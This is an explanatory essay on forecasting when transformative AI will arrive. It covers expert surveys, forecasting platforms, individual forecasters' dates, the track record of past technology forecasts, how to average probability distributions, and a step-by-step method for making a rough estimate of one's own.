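A survey can also mislead if the people who reply expect different dates from those who don't. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to answer them. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many were written from the viewpoint of people who fear that AI will destroy humanity. If many sceptics decline for this reason, the average date will be too early.

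AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that such effects are small. The survey invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how much people already worried about AI could have shifted the result.

Two other biases probably make the average forecast too late. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did reply expected machines to master every task 11 years sooner than other respondents did. Staff at the leading AI companies, who know the most about unreleased models, are probably also under-represented, because their employers now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names.

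### Forecasting platforms and panels

Forecasters on the site Metaculus can revise their forecasts whenever news arrives, so its figures are more current than a survey's. Over five years, the average forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about 5, according to Forethought. The site's main AGI question requires a single system that can, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test and assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. Because of the model car requirement, the question could stay open after AI had taken over most office work.

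The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually accurate forecasting records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's results from April and May. Panelists forecast the arrival of a commercial AI that can outperform a strong professional (better than 90% of colleagues) in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agrees that it exists.

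The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen by then, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047. People often quote such a median without the condition, which makes the expected date look too early. Multiplying by 0.8 gives the experts an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts their overall median in the late 2050s.

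This milestone is easier than AI Impacts' because it leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost more than people, yet the panel's date is later than 2042. This may be partly because panellists have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology, and a sceptical majority could take years to agree that AGI exists. The panel may also be slow to notice progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

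Specialists also thought acceleration more likely than generalists did in a pilot study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024, while superforecasters gave 8%.

### Individual forecasts in late 2026

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop the method companies use to train chatbots on human feedback, gave his forecast in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that Zvi (2026) summarises. Patel had changed his own mind shortly before, and he explains why in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives the forecasts of Kokotajlo and of Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz's forecast is in thezvi, and Scott Alexander's is in Astral Codex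 Ten's *My AI Opinions*.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI much better than people at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows down |
| Patel | AI as good at AI research as the best people | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
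| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Ord | AI able to take over the world if it wanted to, and doubling the pace of science and technology | Median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years (early 2026) |

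The forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones. Ord's requires discovery to speed up in the world at large, while Mowshowitz's requires only a system that can take over AI research.

Kokotajlo and Erdil trace their disagreement to whether AI could improve itself very far using a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Erdil doubts it and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Patel found that they agreed on more than he had expected. But a forecaster who gives 20% can have a median date of 2040, while one who gives just over 50% has a median before 2029. A moderate disagreement about one mechanism can therefore look like a disagreement of more than a decade.

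### Shared evidence and personal interests

Several of these people changed their forecasts in the same few weeks, for many of the same reasons. METR's assessment of Anthropic influenced Christiano and Patel, as well as Lifland and colleagues, who now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Christiano and Patel also cite AI's recent results in mathematics. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to take 27 years to solve a problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize, but an OpenAI system solved one in 2026.

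If METR overestimated the acceleration, all of these forecasts are too early. Someone who has already adjusted for METR's findings shouldn't adjust again each time another forecaster does. Mowshowitz similarly complained that many people were only catching up with what the companies had been saying for months.

Personal interests are harder to correct for. In January 2025 Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. His company raises money on the promise of such systems, but he sees results that outsiders don't. The Economist, in an article quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suggested that some of the grandest claims about AI may be partly marketing. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged people to be suspicious of her views because the company pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje,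 tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026).

But employment doesn't determine what people forecast. Erdil works for an AI company and expects later dates than Kokotajlo, who left one and wants the whole industry to slow down. Campaigners also have an interest in near dates, which make their cause more urgent. It is safer to judge a forecast by the evidence offered for it than to guess at the forecaster's motives, and to discount a company leader's date when the evidence for it is secret.

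### How far the dates have moved since 2020

In late 2019, AI researchers gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2060, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). By the end of 2024 the equivalent date was 2042, though the definitions differ slightly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) found that forecasts from prediction markets and models based on computation had moved further, from the middle of the century to the 2030s.

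A "short" timeline also used to mean 10 to 20 years, which many people now call long, as Helen Toner observed in an essay that Ord cites. In 2025, Erdil's median date for automating remote work was 2045, and he now gives 2040 for full automation. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

Forecasters have revised their dates in both directions. Between 2023 and early 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution moved later while Erdil's moved earlier, and Kokotajlo's has since moved back towards earlier dates. Forecasters who can predict which way they will next change their minds should change them now, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that people have reacted too slowly. The surveys since 2022 fit this pattern, but three waves are too few to be sure.

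### Ord's case for a wide distribution

Ord thinks most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Intelligent, well-informed people still disagree by decades, and he argues that nobody is in a good position to dismiss any of the main camps, because their members come from different fields and rely on evidence that no single person can fully judge. Someone with a narrow distribution has to think it very unlikely that the others are closer to the truth, yet in a dispute between equals they are about half the time. Each person's distribution should therefore cover those of the other camps, and be wider still because many of the experts are themselves very unsure.

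The argument relies mainly on the claim that no camp can be dismissed, but that doesn't mean every camp deserves equal weight. One reason to give some people's forecasts more weight is that they have more information. METR's staff saw evidence that Anthropic removed from the published assessment, and employees of AI companies use models that nobody else can test. If these people expected early dates and everyone else expected late ones, the rest of us should move most of the way towards the early dates.

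The division is less neat in practice, since Erdil is an insider at one company and METR's own staff disagreed about some of what they saw at another. Kokotajlo and Erdil still disagreed after comparing their reasons at length. They differ most on how far AI can improve itself without human involvement, and no company has data on that because it hasn't happened yet. Private information is most useful for judging what AI can do now and in the next year. It is therefore a good reason to give insiders' forecasts extra weight for 2027, but a weaker reason to dismiss the chance of arrival in the 2040s.

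A second objection is that new evidence should narrow the range. Ord's distribution, published months before METR's assessment, gave transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years. Suppose METR's findings were four times as likely if transformative AI is coming within those five years as if it isn't. The odds would rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so the chance of arrival by early 2031 would be 50%, and the median would move from 2038 to 2031.

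The far end of the interval moves much less in practical terms. The total probability of all later years shrinks from 80% to 50%, so the new 90% date is the same as the old 84% date. A smooth curve through Ord's figures puts that date in the 2080s, whereas the old 90% date was 2126. The 80% interval would still be more than half a century wide. Narrowing it much further would take evidence against late dates in particular, such as evidence that AI learns quickly even where feedback takes years. The forecast should change, as the objection says, but the chance of early arrival can rise sharply while a long tail of late dates remains.

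### How to average distributions

Ord suggests that mixing the distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil is a reasonable choice. To mix distributions, a forecaster averages the probabilities that people give to each year. Averaging the dates gives a different result if, for example, one person spreads their probability evenly over the ten years from 2027 to 2036 and another does so over 2037 to 2046. All dates in the table are ends of years.

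| | First person | Second person | Average of probabilities | Average of dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival by 2031 | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 10% date | 2027 | 2037 | 2028 | 2032 |
| Median | 2031 | 2041 | 2036 | 2036 |
| 90% date | 2035 | 2045 | 2044 | 2040 |
| Width of 80% interval | 8 years | 8 years | 16 years | 8 years |

Averaging the two people's dates and averaging their probabilities both give a median of 2036. But averaging the dates removes any chance of arrival in the next five years, even though one of them thinks that is as likely as not. Averaging the probabilities keeps some chance of it and makes the interval twice as wide.

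The extra width comes from the disagreement. Statisticians measure spread by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean date. When each person has equal weight:

variance of the mixture = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

Here each person's distribution has a variance of 8.3 and the means lie 5 years either side of the middle, so the mixture has a variance of 8.3 + 25 = 33.3. The last term is the variance of the means, which is zero only if everyone has the same mean. Otherwise the mixture is wider than the individual distributions are on average, though one very unsure person's distribution can still be wider than the mixture.

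The ordinary average is insensitive to differences between very small probabilities. In an example from Adamczewski, the average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and lowering the first forecast tenfold, to 0.1%, only reduces the average to 5.05%. Multiplying the two odds together and taking the square root instead gives odds equivalent to 3.2% and 1.0%. This method responds properly to a confident forecaster, but it also gives great influence to an overconfident one. It fails in the 2023 survey because many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that they determine the result alone.

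In a small group, the choice of formula matters less than the choice of forecasters. Kokotajlo puts the chance of arrival before 2029 at over 50%, which I take as 55%. Erdil puts it at 20%, and Ord put it at about 10%, though for a somewhat harder milestone. The ordinary average is 28%, and the average based on odds is 24%. Leaving Kokotajlo out lowers the ordinary average to 15%, and counting him twice raises it to 35%. Adding Christiano and Patel with equal weight would also raise the ordinary average, but much of the increase would come from counting METR's assessment again.

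## How well past technology forecasts did

The American historian Henry Adams had derived a law of acceleration from the growth of coal output. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). That date has passed, but Adams never described an event that would have proved him right or wrong.

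### What a fair test needs

To score a forecast, we need a precise claim and a date. To judge the forecaster, we also need to know how confident they were and how well a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, would have done on the same questions. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked for studies that met these conditions and covered a varied set of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, but found none.

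Many old forecasts are too vague to check. In 1964, forecasters predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 and "reliable" weather forecasts some time between 1972 and 1988, without saying what would count as either. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check (it reached about 370). But even a precise forecast can be hard to check. In 1980, forecasters expected 400 cities to have passed a million people by 2000, but the available figures didn't cover that exact year.

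Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities and had little reason to be careful. Muehlhauser found no sign that they later checked their own predictions, even in the most prominent long-range studies.

A person who is right half the time may be a good forecaster or a terrible one, depending on how confident they were. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Someone who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.16 (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²). If they are right only half the time, they score 0.34, which is worse than if they had always said 50%.

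The psychologist Philip Tetlock came closest to a fair test in his study of political experts, because each question had a fixed set of answers and he could compare the experts with random guessing. But most of the "long-term" forecasts he reported in 2005 looked only three to five years ahead. Accuracy fell towards chance at that range, though Muehlhauser found the drop smaller than he had expected from how people cite the study.

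### A hundred innovations by 2000

The most famous list of long-range technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research group. They named 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds grade each forecast on a five-point scale, and counted it as accurate if its average was in the top two grades. About 45% of the forecasts were accurate by this measure.

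The rate was about 80% in computing and communication and below about 50% in every other field. The judges gave some of their best grades to the business use of computers and cheap worldwide communication, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright argues that the computing forecasts did better because the technology was already steadily improving and getting cheaper by 1967, so forecasters could extend a trend that continued.

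Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, thinks they expected about that share to come true. His best evidence is their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have accepted bets at odds somewhere between 1:5 and 5:1. Those odds correspond to probabilities of 17% to 83%, so Kahn and Wiener must have considered the innovations on their main list more than 83% likely.

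If they gave each forecast 90%, their Brier score was about 0.45, far worse than if they had said 50% every time. Muehlhauser admits it's hard to imagine anyone being so sure of such radical predictions. But even at 83% the score would be 0.39, so the overconfidence doesn't depend much on how we read that sentence.

### Whether it happens and when it happens

A forecaster can correctly predict a technology but be wrong by decades about when it will arrive. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye et al. (2013) assessed both whether predicted events happened and how accurate the predicted dates were. The events that experts predicted happened most often, but quantitative methods, such as fitting a trend, gave the most accurate dates.

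Among technology forecasts, 38–39% of those looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, according to Kott and Perconti (2018) in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. A forecast counted as a success if it missed the event's date by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years and a 30-year forecast by nine.

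Muehlhauser then commissioned a follow-up that covered only forecasts looking ten or more years ahead, on technology, population, energy and the economy. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents and could check 435 of them. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| How people made the forecast | Forecasts checked | Documents | Right within 30% |
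|---|---|---|---|
| Extending measured trends | 80 | 3 | 48% |
| Judging trends without numbers | 37 | 1 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 5 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 4 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 1 | 16% |
| Picking a date at random | – | – | 21% |

Forecasts based on trends again did best. But Mullins took almost all of the expert forecasts from a 1964 report by the research organisation RAND, so the table compares a few documents as much as it compares methods. The results also don't support Mullins's conclusion that every method beats a random guess. The statistical test could show only that a method was worse than guessing, and failing to show that is not evidence that the method is better. Muehlhauser also found random guessing an unconvincing standard.

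Two of the 2013 findings don't hold up in this larger set. Only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts in the main analysis came true at any date, compared with 52 of 78 based on measured trends, so experts were no longer better at predicting whether something would happen. Accuracy also didn't fall for forecasts that looked further ahead, as 36% of those over more than 20 years succeeded, compared with 34% of ten-year forecasts. The mix of subjects may partly explain this second result, because population changes slowly and population forecasts did relatively well (41%, compared with 37% for technology and 18% for the economy).

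Both studies found that forecasts were too early about as often as they were too late. But Mullins could measure the error only for events that had happened, and about 44% of the forecasts in the analysis were about events that hadn't. Leaving those forecasts out removes the worst cases of optimism. People who plan around a predicted date therefore have more reason to worry about a long delay than about the event coming early by the same amount.

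### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti's own results look far better. They collected 81 forecasts of the military technology of 2020 from five sources, including a novel, written between 1991 and 2000. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, communication and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection.

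This was an easier test because a forecast counted as true if, by 2020, anyone in the world had completed and tested a working system, put one on sale or used one experimentally. That standard is close to demonstration, the earliest of the events people call arrival. A forecast also counted equally whether the system appeared in 2001 or 2019, so we can learn little from the 0.76 about how well the forecasts predicted dates.

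Kott and Perconti also had to simplify the forecasts. They turned an author's statement that something might be possible given enough progress into a plain prediction that it would exist. They had no simple method to compare the forecasts with, and they counted only what the forecasters predicted, not the important technologies that the forecasters missed. They think this omission may be a much deeper limitation than the difficulty of marking vague forecasts, because failing to foresee a technology is as serious as wrongly predicting one.

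In a 1981 study, forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen within 30 years and nine wouldn't. They were right about 13. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably knew something, though 18 questions are too few to say how much.

### Scoring the same futurists twice

Holden Karnofsky wanted to know whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future. He asked the research firm Arb to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because they were famous for their fiction rather than for predicting well. Arb scored only predictions from their non-fiction. The table, drawn from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead. Its last column counts every ambiguous prediction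 and near miss as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ambiguous left out | Share right, ambiguous counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky thinks this is a respectable record for people who were mostly guessing. Asimov, for example, correctly predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. Heinlein did much worse. Arb could settle 17 of his difficult predictions, and one was right. Karnofsky argues that people should take today's AI forecasts at least as seriously as these writers' predictions, because the forecasters put in far more work.

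A stricter scorer would count near misses as wrong and also discount some of the predictions that Arb marked right. Some of these say only that something "may well" happen, which no outcome could contradict, and others were safe, such as Heinlein's prediction that there would be no time travel. But stricter scoring doesn't always lower the score. When Karnofsky posted the essay on LessWrong, a reader objected that Arb had marked Heinlein wrong for writing in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years. The first person reached orbit in 1961.

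Ray Kurzweil's score depends even more on the scoring rules. His admirers credit him with 127 correct predictions out of 147, or 86%, including some that were a year or two off. Of the 59 checkable predictions on the list they cite, only 4 (7%) came true exactly as written, and those were mostly unadventurous. Karnofsky calls Kurzweil's record mediocre to fine, based on volunteers' scores for predictions he made in 1999. For 2009, the volunteers judged about as many true or partly true as false or partly false. For 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

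The generous and strict scores are useful for different purposes. If bold predictions come true a third to a half of the time, a bold prediction about AI is well worth preparing for, and Karnofsky's argument depends only on that. But the same record is little help in judging dates. Most of the three writers' predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Only 18 of the difficult predictions about technology had a definite date and a clear result, and 11 of those were right.

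### Predictions of AI

Early AI researchers were too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Critics have suggested that people who hope AI will save them from death may predict that it will arrive just in time to do so.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested whether forecasters tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive just before their own deaths. They compared 95 predictions with the forecasters' life expectancies and found no such pattern. More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever people had made them, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'.

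A prediction that a technology will arrive in 20 years can attract interest, but the forecaster will seldom have to answer for it. That is a good reason to distrust such a date if no calculation supports it. It's a weaker objection to a forecast for 2027 or 2028, which will soon be easy to check. Since 2020, many forecasters have also predicted advances too late, as Cotra did by assuming that algorithms would improve slowly. The predictions from the 1960s that proved too early therefore don't justify adding years to every current date.

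### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most forecasts because it predicts intermediate steps as well as the outcome, with figures for measures such as revenue and coding uplift. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project compared these figures with what had happened and estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which metrics it used and how it combined them. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

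The group thought its description of early 2026, when AI takes over much of the coding, had been very close. Its prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones was also roughly right, since one index put the gap at about four months. But in the scenario, China's government has brought the country's AI companies together by mid-2026, which hadn't happened. The group's largest numerical error was in predicting how important the public would consider AI, which had hardly changed in the survey the group had chosen.

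This is a good record for a detailed scenario, but the authors graded their own work, and the first 16 months were the least surprising part. The scenario's most extreme claims are about 2027 and later.

The forecasters' revisions show how hard it was to tell whether their forecast was on track. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. A large part of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. Within three months, the AI Futures Project had moved its dates earlier. Lifland and colleagues then inferred the 1.7-fold acceleration from METR's assessment of Anthropic, though even their most aggressive model had given it a less than 4% chance.

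An event with a 4% chance happens one time in 25, so this doesn't refute the model, but it should considerably reduce our trust in it. If a rival model had given the same event a 20% chance, the evidence would multiply the odds in the rival's favour by at least five. Others were also surprised. According to thezvi, METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

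By one measure, AI went from behind the scenario in August to five months ahead of it in November. Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion because the length of real tasks that AI completes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied. Both conclusions can be right, because AI may help researchers a great deal while still failing at long tasks on its own. Naam's measure is closer to what an Automated Coder must do, while METR's is more relevant to how soon the next models will arrive.

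### Why dates are hard to get right

Forecasters can add up only the steps they know about. Suppose a project has five known steps of two years each, for a total of ten years. If each step, including any added ones, has a 30% chance of revealing the need for another two-year step, the expected time is 10/(1 − 0.3), or just over 14 years. With a 50% chance, it is 20 years. Gene therapy needed an extra step of this kind when patients in early trials developed leukaemia and researchers had to find safer viruses.

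In 2025, Lifland's model gave December 2028 for a milestone slightly harder than the Automated Coder, but he set his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes and obstacles he couldn't name. In August 2026 he thought the later date looked better. An adjustment like this is reasonable, but there is no good way to calculate its size. METR's findings three months later were a reminder that a model can also leave out things that speed up progress.

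Slight differences in how fast progress accelerates can also lead to very different dates, as Mowshowitz points out in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Suppose a technology is ten doublings away and the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, all ten take 6.5 years. If each takes 10% more, they take 16 years. The second doubling would take 10.8 months in the first case and 13.2 in the other, and noisy measurements could easily hide that difference. Much of the warning time has gone by the time the data clearly favour one case.

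A correct forecast of a trend can also lead to a wrong conclusion about what people will do. In 1998 the futurist Patrick Dixon rightly expected phone lines to become much cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005, but people bought mobile phones instead.

Forecasts can change the events they describe. For decades, chip companies planned around a shared forecast of how fast transistors would shrink and competed to beat it, which helped make it come true. Fisher and Severini think that belief in transformative AI has a similar effect, because each company that expects it wants to be first. Alarming forecasts can have the opposite effect. The Indian Express reports that in 2026 Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown in response to several hacking incidents involving AI agents, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Forecasts that assumed no slowdown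 would also go untested if one happened.

Finally, each technology arrives only once, so even the outcome won't tell us much about who forecast it well. Suppose one person gives superhuman AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029 and another gives it 20%, roughly as Kokotajlo and Erdil do. Someone who trusts their judgement equally today should be 71% confident that the first is the better forecaster if superhuman AI arrives by then, and 62% confident that the second is if it doesn't. Weather forecasters can be compared over thousands of days, but people who forecast AI have to argue about which past technologies it resembles. Fisher and Severini conclude that much of the dispute is about the history of technology, on which AI researchers have no special authority.

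### Computing and everything else

Studies have found most consistently that people forecast computing better than other technologies. Albright found this pattern for 1967–2000, Kott and Perconti for 2020, and Fye and colleagues for computers and robots in their collection. In Kott and Perconti's study of military forecasts, 36 of 38 forecasts about information technology were at least half right, compared with 30 of 43 about physical technology. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. If a forecast has to be more than half right to count as a success, the figure is 3.5%.

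If Albright is right about the cause, forecasts are more reliable when whatever limits progress has followed a long, steady trend. AI has such trends in computation and in the cost of chips, so forecasts of how much computation the largest training run will use in 2028 deserve more trust than most long-range forecasts. Forecasts of when an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive deserve less trust, because they also depend on a threshold that nobody has measured. Simon's prediction failed even though computers improved enormously over the next 20 years, because he underestimated how much improvement was needed.

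The price of reading DNA has fallen steadily, but trials and failed drugs delay treatments more than that price does. Biotechnology forecasts are therefore best compared with Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in fields where less than half of the innovations they considered very likely within 33 years arrived in that time. Those fields include energy and weapons as well as medicine, so the comparison is rough. Still, someone who feels 90% sure that parents will be able to use lab-grown eggs by 2060 should probably lower that estimate, perhaps to between 50% and 70%, unless they can point to progress on safety testing as well as in the laboratory.

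The same caution applies to the physical side of AI. The abilities of software that designs a robot factory may follow the trends in computing, but the factory's opening date depends on construction, permits and machinery, which forecasters have found harder to predict.

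## Making a rough guess of your own, step by step

Forecasters have often missed by decades, but anyone who plans around transformative AI still needs a number. Combining several methods into a rough estimate takes about an afternoon:

1. Name the milestone and the date precisely enough that two people would later agree on whether it had happened.
2. State whether the estimate assumes that nobody deliberately slows the technology down.
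3. Estimate the chance of arrival by that date with each method that applies.
4. Give each method a weight, with the weights adding up to 100%, and take the weighted average.
5. Widen the result to allow for errors that all the methods may share.
6. Repeat for a few other dates and check the yearly chances they imply.
7. Write down what evidence would change the answer, and by how much.

### Three estimates for the end of 2031

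The milestone in this example is AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress by the end of 2031, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Laplace's rule, applied to 70 years without AGI, gives about 7%. A wide expert view, which gives some probability to every serious camp, might put it at 20%. A feedback model, in which AI keeps speeding up its own development, might give 80%. These estimates are illustrative and don't fit the milestone perfectly, since the first is based on AGI and the expert view may already allow for some slowdown.

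With weights of 10%, 45% and 45%, the average is:

0.10 × 7% + 0.45 × 20% + 0.45 × 80% = 46%

With weights of 10%, 70% and 20%, the answer is 31%. Two people can accept all three inputs and still differ by 15 percentage points because they weight them differently. Moving 10 points of weight from the expert view to the feedback model adds 6 points to the answer, while cutting the elapsed-time figure from 7% to 2% subtracts only half a point. Most of the afternoon is therefore best spent deciding how much to trust the feedback model.

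The recent record is a reason to trust it more. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters underestimated progress most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Most of what the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. But that record is short and mostly concerns what AI can do, while this milestone requires a change in the world's technology.

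Naam found a gap between benchmarks and real work, which is a reason to trust the feedback model less. Someone who can't choose between these arguments could plan for a chance of 31% to 46%.

Both figures still assume no slowdown. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown, and a slowdown would cut the probability to 10%, the 46% becomes 35%.

### Allowing for what the methods leave out

Averaging accounts for disagreement between the methods, but not for mistakes they share. A simple correction is to reserve a tenth of the weight for a vague guess, such as 25%, to cover whatever all three have missed. This lowers the 46% to 44% and the 31% to 30%. The correction is larger for confident forecasts, so someone who trusted only the feedback model would go from 80% to about 75%.

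Professional forecasters also adjust their models by judgement. The AI Futures Project publishes its models' outputs separately from its "all-things-considered forecasts", which include such adjustments. In the group's August 2026 update, Eli Lifland forecast a later date for the Automated Coder than his model gave, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and because it assumed that the supply of useful training data would keep pace with better algorithms. He made a smaller allowance for mistakes than in 2025 because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. He also forecast faster progress after the Automated Coder than the model projected, because the model left out AI's help in designing and making chips.

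Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He did see some reasons to expect earlier dates. Early results from P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging which research ideas were promising, at least on tasks with checkable answers, and he expected spending on chips to be higher than in the model. But he worried that AI's unreliable reasoning and failure to do what people want might become the main obstacle, and he also allowed for problems he couldn't name.

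Taking 10 points off both figures delays the forecast and also lowers the hazard rate. In the model, the chance that the Automated Coder still hasn't arrived falls from 30% to 10% over those five years, which implies a hazard rate of about 20% a year. In Halstead's forecast it falls from 40% to 20%, which implies 13% a year. He was in effect saying that any obstacle remaining in 2030 would probably be hard to overcome.

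Halstead also adjusted the time between the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI, turning two worries about the model into numbers that other people can argue with. Because the model ignored faster chip production, he capped this time in each simulation at two, five or ten years, or not at all, with equal chances. In about a quarter of the simulations he also set a minimum of six months, in case real research has unavoidable steps that the model lacks.

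Judgement doesn't always improve a forecast. In August, Lifland's caution about the model's mistakes pushed his dates later. Within three months, METR's assessment of Anthropic had moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027, according to *Quickly, There's No Time*.

### Checking the yearly chances

The next table extends the example to other dates. The elapsed-time figures come from Laplace's rule, and the rest are again illustrative.

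| By the end of | Elapsed time | Expert view | Feedback model | Weights 10/45/45 | Weights 10/70/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 3% | 9% | 55% | 29% | 18% |
| 2031 | 7% | 20% | 80% | 46% | 31% |
| 2036 | 12% | 45% | 90% | 62% | 51% |
| 2046 | 22% | 62% | 95% | 73% | 65% |

With weights of 10/45/45, the hazard rate is about 16% a year in 2027 and 2028, 9% a year from 2029 to 2031, and 7% a year in the five years after that. If 16% seems too high for a change in the whole world's technology, the figure to lower is the feedback model's 55%, which may be the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by 2028 rather than of its effects on the world.

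The falling rate is not a mistake. The feedback model gave arrival by the end of 2028 a 55% chance, so if nothing has happened by then, it deserves less trust. Multiplying each method's weight by the chance it gave to non-arrival shows how much less:

- elapsed time: 10 × 0.97 = 9.7
- expert view: 45 × 0.91 = 41.0
- feedback model: 45 × 0.45 = 20.3

The feedback model's share of the total is then 29%, down from 45%. By the end of 2031 it would be 17%.

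### How far a surprising report should move the estimate

Writing down what would change the answer, the last item on the list, makes it harder to explain away bad news later. Todd could see that his forecast had been too slow because in March 2025 he had written down numbers for the end of 2026. The AI Futures Project plans to revise its forecasts every quarter and lists the reasons for each change.

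Suppose someone gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2031, then reads a report that was three times as likely to appear if the technology will arrive by then as if it won't. Imagine 100 possible futures. In 30 of them the technology arrives by 2031, and the report appears in 60% of those, or 18. In the other 70 the report appears in 20%, or 14. The report therefore appears in 32 futures, and the technology arrives by 2031 in 18 of them, so the new estimate is about 56%. The same calculation in odds is to multiply 3:7 by three, which gives 9:7.

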